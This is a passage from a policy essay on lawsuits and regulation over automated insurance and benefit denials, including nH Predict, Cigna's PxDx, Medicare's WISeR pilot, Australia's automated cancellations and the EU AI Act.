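He then dismissed five of their seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on any matter that federal standards already cover (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). To decide whether UnitedHealth had acted in bad faith, the court would have to decide whether its denials were reasonable, and Medicare rules already govern how insurers make those decisions. The claims under state insurance statutes failed for the same reason.

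The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived because of one sentence in UnitedHealth's plan documents, which stated that the company's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on members' care. A court can check whether the company kept that promise without ruling on anyone's medical needs.

The case is therefore about who decided. A patient whose doctor-reviewer carefully reached a terrible decision would have no claim under this sentence, while a patient whose denial was medically correct might have one if software made it. UnitedHealth could also change the sentence. If it told future members that "clinical staff and software" make decisions, they would lose this argument even if every denial stayed the same. (Federal rules on how Medicare plans must decide would still apply, but the regulator would have to enforce them.)

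UnitedHealth calls the allegations unfounded and says medical directors make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). If the evidence shows that they do, the company has kept its promise and should win, however often its denials were wrong.

### What UnitedHealth must hand over

Plaintiffs can hardly prove who made a decision without the insurer's own files. UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the named patients only and settle whether software had replaced doctors in their cases. The court refused, and in March 2026 a magistrate judge ruled on what the company must produce. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), UnitedHealth must disclose:

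- how nH Predict works, who developed it, and whether they designed it to supplant doctors' decisions
- any savings on rehabilitation that it expected from buying naviHealth
- records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care
- its internal AI Review Board's work on the tool, and the names of the board's members.

The pay and discipline records may matter most, since they could show whether staff risked their jobs by departing from the prediction. The judge also ordered documents going back to January 2017 so that the plaintiffs can compare UnitedHealth's practices before and after it began using nH Predict in July 2019. She cited a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool. The increase is suggestive, but the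 company changed both its contractor and its software, so it is unclear which caused it.

UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind nH Predict, because the judge was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. This follows from the earlier ruling, since the plaintiffs can show that the model replaced a doctor without knowing how accurate it is. Accuracy would have mattered much more to the bad-faith claim, which federal law had barred. The suit that made the "90% error rate" famous may therefore end without anyone measuring the tool's errors.

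### Who would receive the money

The plaintiffs' main measure of loss is also unusual. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they paid for doctors to make decisions that software made instead. They have proposed ordinary compensation for the breach as an alternative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the overpayment was $5 a month and a million people belonged to the plans for a year. UnitedHealth would owe $60 million, but each member would receive only $60, whether they had never made a claim or their family had paid $70,000 for a nursing home. The approach suits a class action because everyone receives the same sum. Compensating people for their actual losses would mean examining each patient's care and bills, which gives a judge a reason to refuse to treat them as a class.

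In September 2026, a Tennessee judge refused to certify a class of BlueCross BlueShield members who had been denied proton-beam treatment for cancer, because working out each patient's damages would take too much individual calculation (Elletson, 2026, *Cancer Patients Can't Get Class Status In Proton Beam Suit*). In December, in what appears to be the same case, the judge certified a class after a named plaintiff clarified what he was asking for (Ferguson, 2026, *BCBS Of Tenn. Cancer Care Class Gets Cert. On Second Try*).

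In September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth add another defence against the overpayment argument, based on the filed-rate doctrine. This doctrine generally stops courts from awarding damages if doing so would mean second-guessing a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs reply that it should not protect a practice the company never disclosed to the regulator. Any overpayment could also be hard to calculate, because many Medicare Advantage plans charge no premium beyond the standard Medicare one.

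In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies liability and says that certifying a class would be inappropriate. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to request class certification and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. The court has probably postponed those dates, since it extended one of the earlier deadlines in September and then issued another scheduling order.

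### The Humana and Cigna suits

Humana's patients allege that it used nH Predict in the same way, and a Kentucky judge let more of their case proceed. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) allowed claims for breach of contract, breach of good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud. The claim of unjust enrichment, or unfairly keeping money that belongs to someone else, had failed in Minnesota because the plaintiffs there based it on unpaid medical bills. In Kentucky, the claim concerned premiums paid for a service the plaintiffs say they never received, so the judge could consider it without deciding what Medicare covers.

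In the parties' *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), Humana calls the allegations "categorically false" and says that physicians made each denial individually. If doctors judged every case on its facts, Humana probably kept its promise, and its members have too little in common to form a class. The plaintiffs would strengthen both their claim and their case for a class by showing that a single tool drove the denials.

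The Cigna suit concerns PxDx, the code-matching system behind the reported 1.2-second reviews, and falls under the federal law on employee benefit plans. Under the plan, a medical director was to decide what was medically necessary. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd held that Cigna could not reasonably treat this requirement as met when "a medical director pushes the button", Courthouse News reports. He let some patients proceed with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members, but dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

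Cigna (2025) denies in its answer that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label matters little here, because the plan's wording concerns the medical director's role and would apply equally to a paper list of codes. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). None of the three cases has reached trial.

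### When the Labor Department sues

The government can sometimes sue instead of patients. In 2023 the US Department of Labor sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that runs health plans for employers. It alleged that UMR had denied emergency-room claims based on diagnosis codes, although the plans required it to consider whether a sensible person without medical training would have thought the situation was an emergency. The department also objected to bulk denials of claims for urine drug tests. UMR settled by paying about $20 million into a fund for patients.

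A public enforcer has large advantages over a patient disputing a $900 bill. It can demand records before it sues and seek money for people who never knew that anyone had broken the rules. But it can bring only a few cases, and its priorities may change with the government.

Federal benefit-plan law also limits what patients can recover. They can generally get the value of the care the plan should have covered, but not punitive damages or compensation for the injury they suffered without that care. If an administrator wrongly refuses to cover a $30,000 operation and the patient becomes disabled, it may owe only the $30,000 it should have paid. An administrator that expects to owe no more than this has little financial reason to be careful.

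### Colossus and the price of an injury

Motor insurers faced a similar dispute long before the current lawsuits. Colossus, a program sold by Computer Sciences Corporation, helped insurers value injuries, including pain and suffering. An adjuster entered the injuries and treatment, and Colossus suggested a dollar range. The range depended partly on past settlements that the insurer had selected to "tune" the program to local prices.

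An invented example shows how much the selection can matter. An insurer has ten past payments for a neck injury, nine of $10,000 and one jury award of $60,000. Leaving out the jury award lowers the average from $15,000 to $10,000. Over 20,000 similar claims, that choice saves $100 million, and an honest adjuster who follows the program exactly would never see that it had been made. The insurer might have a respectable reason, since jury cases are unusual and may be a poor guide to ordinary ones, or it might simply want to pay less. In *Low Ball* (2012), a report for the Consumer Federation of America, the former insurance manager Mark Romano argued that insurers could manipulate such programs in this way.

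In 2010 Allstate settled with regulators from more than 40 states after they examined its use of Colossus. The regulators found that Allstate had not tuned or overseen the program consistently, but did not find systematic underpayment. Allstate agreed to pay $10 million, improve its oversight, tune the program uniformly and tell claimants that it might use such software. The money went to the states, and injured drivers who thought their own settlements were too low still had to seek more themselves.

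Her legal position depended on whether the insurer was her own or the other driver's. Insurers owe their own policyholders a duty of good faith, and in many states a policyholder can sue for bad faith if the insurer knew it had no reasonable basis for refusing or underpaying a claim, or recklessly ignored that fact. Damages can exceed the amount of the claim. But in many states, someone injured by another driver cannot sue that driver's insurer for bad faith, because she has no contract with it.

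Lawyers now make similar arguments about newer tools. In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, attorneys at Cohen Ziffer, writing from the policyholders' side, suggest that policyholders in coverage disputes demand the data used to train an insurer's AI, because software that optimises payouts may support a claim of bad faith.

Lower payouts alone are weak evidence that an insurer was not aiming for accuracy, because it is entitled to stop overpaying and a more accurate tool would help it do so. The target that the developers gave the software would be better evidence. A tool built to predict what claims are worth should find underpayments as well as overpayments, and the insurer should correct both. If the developers rewarded the tool only for reducing payments, or if managers saw that it undervalued claims and did not correct it, a jury could reasonably infer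 that accuracy was not the aim.

### Whether damages change conduct

Suppose an insurer wrongly denies care to 10,000 patients and saves $12,000 on each, for a total of $120 million. Only 0.2 percent of patients allegedly appealed nH Predict denials. If the same share sued and all 20 won the cost of their care, the insurer would pay $240,000. To remove the whole gain, a court would have to award each of them $6 million, which is 500 times their loss.

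American courts will almost never do that. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a bad-faith case against a car insurer, the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards could lawfully exceed nine times the compensation. Even at that limit, the 20 patients would receive $2.4 million in total, or 2 percent of what the insurer saved.

A class action raises the insurer's expected cost because everyone in the class can recover money without suing separately. But if the class has a 30 percent chance of winning $120 million, that expected cost is $36 million, still less than the insurer saved by denying the claims. Legal fees, bad publicity and embarrassing internal documents add to the cost, perhaps by a lot. The calculation also assumes that the insurer knows its denials are wrong and cares only about money. Many wrongful denials come from mistakes that managers would correct if they knew about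 them, and a lawsuit may help in those cases mainly by revealing the mistakes.

Michigan's experience suggests that damages work slowly, if at all. The state stopped making fraud findings by software alone in 2015, seven years before its highest court allowed claimants to recover damages. Orders to stop a practice or restore care, like those in Idaho and Arkansas, helped claimants much sooner. There is little direct evidence on how the threat of damages affects insurers, because outsiders can't see which tools insurers dropped or changed on their lawyers' advice.

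Insurers reasonably object that greater liability could lead them to raise premiums to cover the expense, approve treatments that patients do not need, or abandon tools that speed up approvals. They may also have doctors sign off on more decisions without giving them more time to review. The contract suits are especially likely to encourage this because they depend on whether a doctor made the decision. A claim based on the quality of the review would give insurers less reason to do this, but it is harder to prove, and federal law may bar it for Medicare Advantage.

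### Whether vendors should share the cost

NaviHealth served both UnitedHealth and Humana. It is a defendant in the UnitedHealth suit, but Humana is the only defendant in the suit over Humana's use of nH Predict. Mansi and Riedl cite legal scholars who want the developers of medical AI to share liability with doctors, hospital administrators and others whose choices affect patients.

The best argument for holding vendors liable is that a vendor can fix an error for all its customers at once. Suppose five insurers use the same model, and a fault in it causes $800,000 of harm at each. Finding the fault would cost $1 million. An insurer liable only for its own patients would not spend that much to avoid $800,000 in liability, but a vendor liable for the full $4 million would. The insurers could split the cost of testing, but they would have to know they shared a problem, and competitors may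 not tell each other about their errors.

Vendors can fairly reply that they often do not choose the cut-off, the staffing or the time a reviewer gets, and that a customer can turn a cautious estimate into an automatic refusal without asking them. If vendors had to insure against every customer's conduct, small ones might leave the market to a few large ones. A vendor's share of liability should therefore depend on what it controlled, such as the model's accuracy, the warnings it gave and any known fault it failed to correct. How a vendor is paid can also increase its responsibility, for instance if it earns more when the customer spends less.

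Product liability law will not fill this gap in Europe. New EU rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. But they cover only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses such as a family losing a benefit because of faulty software.

Dividing liability could also hurt claimants if they had to prove each party's share, as the federal claimants in Michigan found. It would be simpler to let them recover the full amount from the institution that issued the denial. The institution chose the vendor and can see the contract, so it is much better placed than a claimant to recover part of the money from the vendor afterwards, if the contract allows it. An agency that has agreed to cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees will have to pay the rest itself, and should know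 that before it signs.

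## Testing and supervising the whole system

A supervisor can act for everyone a faulty system affects, including claimants who never complained, while an appeal corrects one case at a time. It can also act sooner than a court can award damages, which usually come years after the system starts refusing people. To do this, the supervisor needs proof that the system works before it launches, random audits of denials, separate figures for different groups, control over later changes, and the power to suspend the system.

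### Proof before launch

Green argues that human oversight can make a faulty tool look safe, so he proposes a new burden of proof for agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why it suits the decision and show evidence that staff can oversee it as the agency claims. The public and its representatives would then review the case, and the agency could use the algorithm only with their approval.

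In Arkansas and Idaho, nobody outside the state government found the faults until claimants sued. Green's proposal would have required Arkansas to test its software on real cases before using it. That would probably have exposed the error in how it handled cerebral palsy, because nurses already knew roughly how much care those patients received.

An agency can run such a trial without risk to claimants by having the model score real cases while staff decide them as before. Experts then check a random sample of the denials the model would have issued. If they find no wrong denials in a sample of 300, the true share is probably below 1 percent, but if they find none in a sample of 30, it could still be almost 10 percent. The agency should also test its reviewers, for example by planting errors, because having a clinician check every denial protects claimants only if clinicians notice the errors.

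Cost is a serious objection to running a trial. A county that would save $100,000 a year with a new tool can't spend $300,000 to prove that it works. Agencies that use the same model could share a trial, though each would still need to check that its own claimants and staff were similar enough to those in the trial.

Delaying a tool to test it can also hurt claimants. When the pandemic slowed unemployment payments, a year of tests would not have helped people who had no income that month. The proof required, like other safeguards, should therefore increase with the tool's influence on the outcome. A short trial may be enough for software that only speeds up approvals, since its mistakes mainly cost the agency money.

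Evaluators should compare a new tool with the existing process, which may itself be bad. Human officials did not have to prove their accuracy before they started issuing SNAP denials, and a rule that tests only new tools could leave careless old practices in place.

### Checks after launch

A model that works at launch can fail later, when the law, the form or the claimants change. Regular audits can catch this if the agency decides in advance what result would make it stop using the model.

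Suppose experts reassess 100 random denials each month, and the agency agrees to suspend denials if the experts find more than 10 wrong. If about 5 percent of denials are normally wrong, the agency would suspend them by chance in about one month in 90. If the share rose to 15 percent, the agency would have about a 90 percent chance of detecting the increase in the first month.

An average error rate can hide harm to a small group. For example, an agency might wrongly refuse 5 percent of all the people who qualify for a benefit, but 12 percent of those who need an interpreter. If one in eight qualifying people needs an interpreter, a random sample of 400 would include only about 50 of them. If the agency had wrongly refused six of those 50, the true rate for the group could be anywhere from about 6 to 24 percent. Checking 400 people from the group would narrow the range to about 9 to 16 percent,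 so the auditor has to sample small groups more heavily. Comparing raw denial rates would take less work, but these can differ because a larger share of one group doesn't qualify.

An agency can keep a set of closed cases with known correct outcomes and run them through the software after every update. It should add new cases whenever the law changes, because the old ones only test whether the software still does what it used to do.

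An agency or insurer that suspends a system also needs a plan for the people waiting for decisions. Claimants keep their money when an agency switches off a system that cuts existing benefits, but patients may wait longer when an insurer switches off one that approves operations. Staff then have to take over, or the insurer has to approve requests automatically for a time.

### Missouri's draft home-care formula

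An audit before launch spared many people in Missouri from losing their care. In 2018 the state's Medicaid agency published a draft formula for deciding who qualifies for help at home with tasks such as eating and dressing. Legal advocates and home-care providers tested it with Upturn, a research and advocacy group, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which helps people challenge such systems.

*Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) gives Upturn's own account of the audit, which projected that more than half of the people receiving care would lose it. After advocates pressed the agency, its final formula removed far fewer people, though some who had received care for years still lost it.

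The test was possible only because Missouri had published its draft. For a wider study, Upturn's researchers requested records from all 50 states and got documents from fewer than half. They obtained the algorithms for only five states, and four states refused outright because of vendors' commercial interests.

The five algorithms gave significantly different results for the same person, although all were supposed to apply the same federal requirement. In Nebraska, consultants offered to adjust the formula so that fewer current recipients would qualify. One consultant told officials that the idea of "eligibility being clear cut is a myth".

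Osman and colleagues conclude that advocates should fight for universal care instead of fairer automation, because arguments over accuracy distract from the political choice about who deserves help. They are right that no audit can settle how generous a state should be. But the Missouri audit seems to have made that choice easier to see. It turned a formula full of weights into a forecast that half of the recipients would lose their care, which any legislator could understand.

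### Australia's automatic cancellations

Software can become unlawful without anyone changing it. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, requires unemployed people to complete activities such as job searches. Those who repeatedly fail to do so without a reasonable excuse can lose their payments.

The law originally required cancellation of income support in certain cases. In April 2022 an amendment gave officials a choice, so somebody had to consider whether cancellation was right for each person. But the software kept cancelling payments automatically until July 2024, and nearly 1,000 people lost their income support. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) calls the cancellations unlawful and their likely effect on people "profound, if not catastrophic".

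The changed-fact test would have found the fault. A tester could have taken a case in which the software cancelled a man's payment, added a note that he was sleeping in his car, and run it again. The note could not have changed the result, because the program had no step at which anyone considered such notes. The old test cases would all have passed, because their expected answers were the ones the old law required.

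The same amendment required the employment department to set up a framework of digital protections, but more than three years later it had not done so. The department told the Commonwealth Ombudsman about the possible problem only in December 2024, five months after the unlawful cancellations ended. While cancellations were paused, it then carried out reviews to make sure decisions under the scheme were lawful.

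The department and Services Australia accepted all seven recommendations in the Ombudsman's report, which called for ways to find and correct automation errors quickly. The department also accepted the recommendations addressed to it in a second report in December 2025, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs traditional Medicare, has seldom required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 it started a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal. In each state, a private technology company reviews doctors' requests for approval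 with the help of AI. A doctor can skip the request and treat the patient, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

In 2024 about 207,500 people in the six states used services on the list, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026). National spending on skin substitutes rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, amid several cases of fraud. CMS therefore has good reason to check bills for them more closely, but most of the growth came from higher prices, which prior authorisation can't reduce. In 2026 CMS also cut the price nationwide.

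A clinician must review a request before the company denies it for not meeting Medicare's coverage rules. This review would satisfy a law against using AI as the sole basis for a denial, but the requirement doesn't show how much time the clinician has or how often clinicians disagree with the software.

### A share of the spending avoided

The companies earn nothing for approving a request. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the payment for each qualifying denial:

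payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends in that area when a patient receives the service. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's contractors in the state already refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier depends on a score that includes accuracy and speed. With an invented benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 10 percent, the payments are:

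| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment per denial | Payment for 1,000 denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $225.00 | $225,000 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $213.75 | $213,750 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $202.50 | $202,500 |

A company that fell from the top score to the bottom could make up the loss with 112 more denials, if nobody overturned them.

CMS's own actuary warned that vendors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS and obtained records that include the actuary's estimates.

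CMS argues that the contracts remove this incentive. According to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company is not paid, or must return the payment, if a denial is overturned on resubmission or appeal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The company pays for these extra reviews but can earn only one payment per patient for a service. CMS also audits decisions, and it can demand a corrective plan, withhold money or end the contract.

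These terms discourage careless denials, but wrongful denials can still be profitable because returning the fee cancels the gain from an error without adding a penalty. Suppose that a wrongful denial is worth $225 to the company if it stands, that doctors get 60 percent of such denials overturned, and that each successful resubmission costs the company $50 to process. The company gains an average of 0.4 × 225 − 0.6 × 50 = $60 per wrongful denial. It would lose money only if doctors overturned more than about 82 percent of them.

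The threat of losing the contract could matter much more, if the companies believe CMS would carry it out. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* mentions termination for a high rate of inaccuracy. The threat's effect also depends on how many decisions the auditors read and whether they look especially for wrongful denials.

CMS also points out that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection, and that some providers abuse Medicare. Doctors in traditional Medicare earn more by treating more, so the old arrangement was biased toward more treatment. Still, paying the reviewer for denials only adds an opposing financial interest. The regional contractors that normally review Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, so they have no direct reason to favor approval or denial.

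The pilot is also introducing an exemption for reliable providers, who must submit at least 10 requests in an assessment period and have at least 90 percent approved. A company can lower this threshold but not raise it. However, the company earns nothing from exempt providers and its own decisions determine who reaches 90 percent, so CMS would need to take particular care in auditing denials for providers just below the threshold.

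### The first three months

CMS found problems quickly. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, a Newsweek article, describes letters that the agency sent to four of the six companies between January and March:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. It was supposed to decide within three.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters on prior authorisation to providers or patients.
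- Virtix Health, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its "denial patterns".
- Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. CMS demanded a corrective plan and threatened to withhold payments.

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed launch schedule and said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. In September, the law firm Parker Poe's alert *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reported that Virtix also had to submit a corrective plan for missing the 72-hour limit.

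The letters show a supervisor using its powers, but mostly over delays and paperwork, which it can detect from dates alone. Somebody has to read patients' files to find out whether denials were correct. Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, and together with another company it refused more than 20,000, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, so a high denial rate might be justified, but it is still a good reason to audit Virtix's decisions.

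Some of the trouble was foreseeable. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS would not delay the start, so Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. That default is sensible for patients because Medicare bears the cost of the unfinished system. But in March, Ohio doctors complained that patients were waiting in pain for answers. Under Green's rule, an agency could not have launched with software in that state, and a delay of a few months would have mattered little in a six-year pilot.

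Delays can burden patients even when nobody denies them care. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who normally drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection. This year he made the trip in February, learned that he needed approval, and had to return about a month later. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks.

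The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, concluded in May that the document launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. It also found that CMS should have submitted that document to Congress first. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December, so Hanson sees the next spending bill as another chance to stop the pilot.

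### Fewer procedures, unknown need

The pilot reduced treatment. In an October research letter in the medical journal JAMA, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the change in the six states with the change in the rest of the country, using data from two years before the launch and six months after it. HealthDay (2026) reports that steroid injections in the spine fell by 15.0 percent relative to their earlier level, and visits for the other listed services fell by 19.5 percent.

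This comparison of states removes the effect of nationwide trends, such as the new price for skin substitutes, as long as they affected both groups of states alike. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the researchers also found no significant change in services that did not need prior authorisation. This makes it more likely that the pilot caused the fall.

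The study can't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, as Neprash herself said. The billing records count treatments, so a patient who avoided a useless injection looks the same as one who needed it and was left in pain. Because some patients waited a long time, part of the fall could also be care they received later.

An audit of denials would miss any patients whose doctors stopped proposing the listed treatments because the paperwork took too long. CMS could look for these patients by comparing the six states with others on emergency visits, painkiller prescriptions and how well patients can walk. If treatment fell while these measures stayed the same, the case that much of it was unnecessary would be considerably stronger.

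### The EU's AI Act

European law will soon require some of these checks. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The high-risk category also includes AI used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It doesn't include AI used for home and motor insurance, or probably a private health insurer's model that only reviews claims.

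| Article | What it requires | Its main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Developers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias, override it and stop it | No proof that reviewers will catch errors |
| 26 | Institutions must assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority, monitor the system, keep its logs and suspend it if it poses a serious risk | The institution mostly monitors itself |
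| 27 | Public bodies, and insurers that use AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, must assess the effects on people's rights before first use and notify a supervisor | No public approval |
| 86 | Institutions must explain the AI's role in a harmful decision and the decision's main elements | The person has to ask |

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year moved Articles 14, 26 and 27 to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Article 86 kept its original date. However, it applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendments also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so claimants may struggle to use it before the end of 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt from the main duties unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

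Article 86 also applies when a person makes the final decision, so it could help many claimants whom Article 22 of the GDPR does not. Article 27, which comes closest to Green's proposal, requires an agency to describe the risks, the planned human oversight and what it will do if things go wrong. But the agency does not have to show that the oversight works, and it notifies the supervisor instead of asking permission.

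The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not cover the home-care points table or Robodebt's averaging.

### American rules and the fight over who makes them

US insurance supervisors rely mainly on powers they already had. The NAIC's 2023 model bulletin on AI covers all state-regulated insurance. According to KFF, the bulletin reminds insurers that decisions made or supported by AI must obey existing law, including bans on unfair practices and discrimination. The bulletin also tells insurers to adopt controls on their use of AI. Supervisors can ask about the development, use and results of any model, including a vendor's, and request its tests and audits.

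This lets a state examine the whole system without waiting for a complaint. But the bulletin does not require an insurer to prove anything before it starts using a system, and asking questions helps little if the supervisor lacks staff who can judge the answers. Some states go further for health insurance. Texas lets its commissioner inspect automated review systems at any time, and California requires periodic checks of accuracy and reliability. None of these state rules governs traditional Medicare, so they do not protect patients in WISeR.

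Colorado tried a broader approach with a 2024 law covering important decisions in areas such as insurance, health care and government services. The law required institutions to manage the risk of discrimination and assess their systems regularly, and it gave people notice, an explanation and a chance of human review. In April 2026 the US Justice Department joined a suit by one of Elon Musk's companies to strike the law down. Within weeks, before any court had ruled, Colorado "gutted its own law", in the words of *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian that opposes the change.

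Colorado's replacement law, due to take effect in January 2027, keeps notices, explanations and human review but drops the duties to assess systems and manage their risks. Most of the remaining protections depend on an individual noticing a bad decision, so an unfair pattern that no single claimant can see is less likely to be discovered.

The suit followed a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules from its 2025 budget bill. Congress could still override many such rules, as the administration has asked. State insurance rules may be harder to override than Colorado's general law, because under a 1945 federal law an Act of Congress normally overrides them only if it specifically concerns insurance.

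The administration also wants to stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. This would be fair to a vendor whose customer ignored its warnings. It should not protect a company that runs the reviews itself, as the WISeR vendors do. But a loosely worded statute could leave the courts to decide whether such a company is protected.
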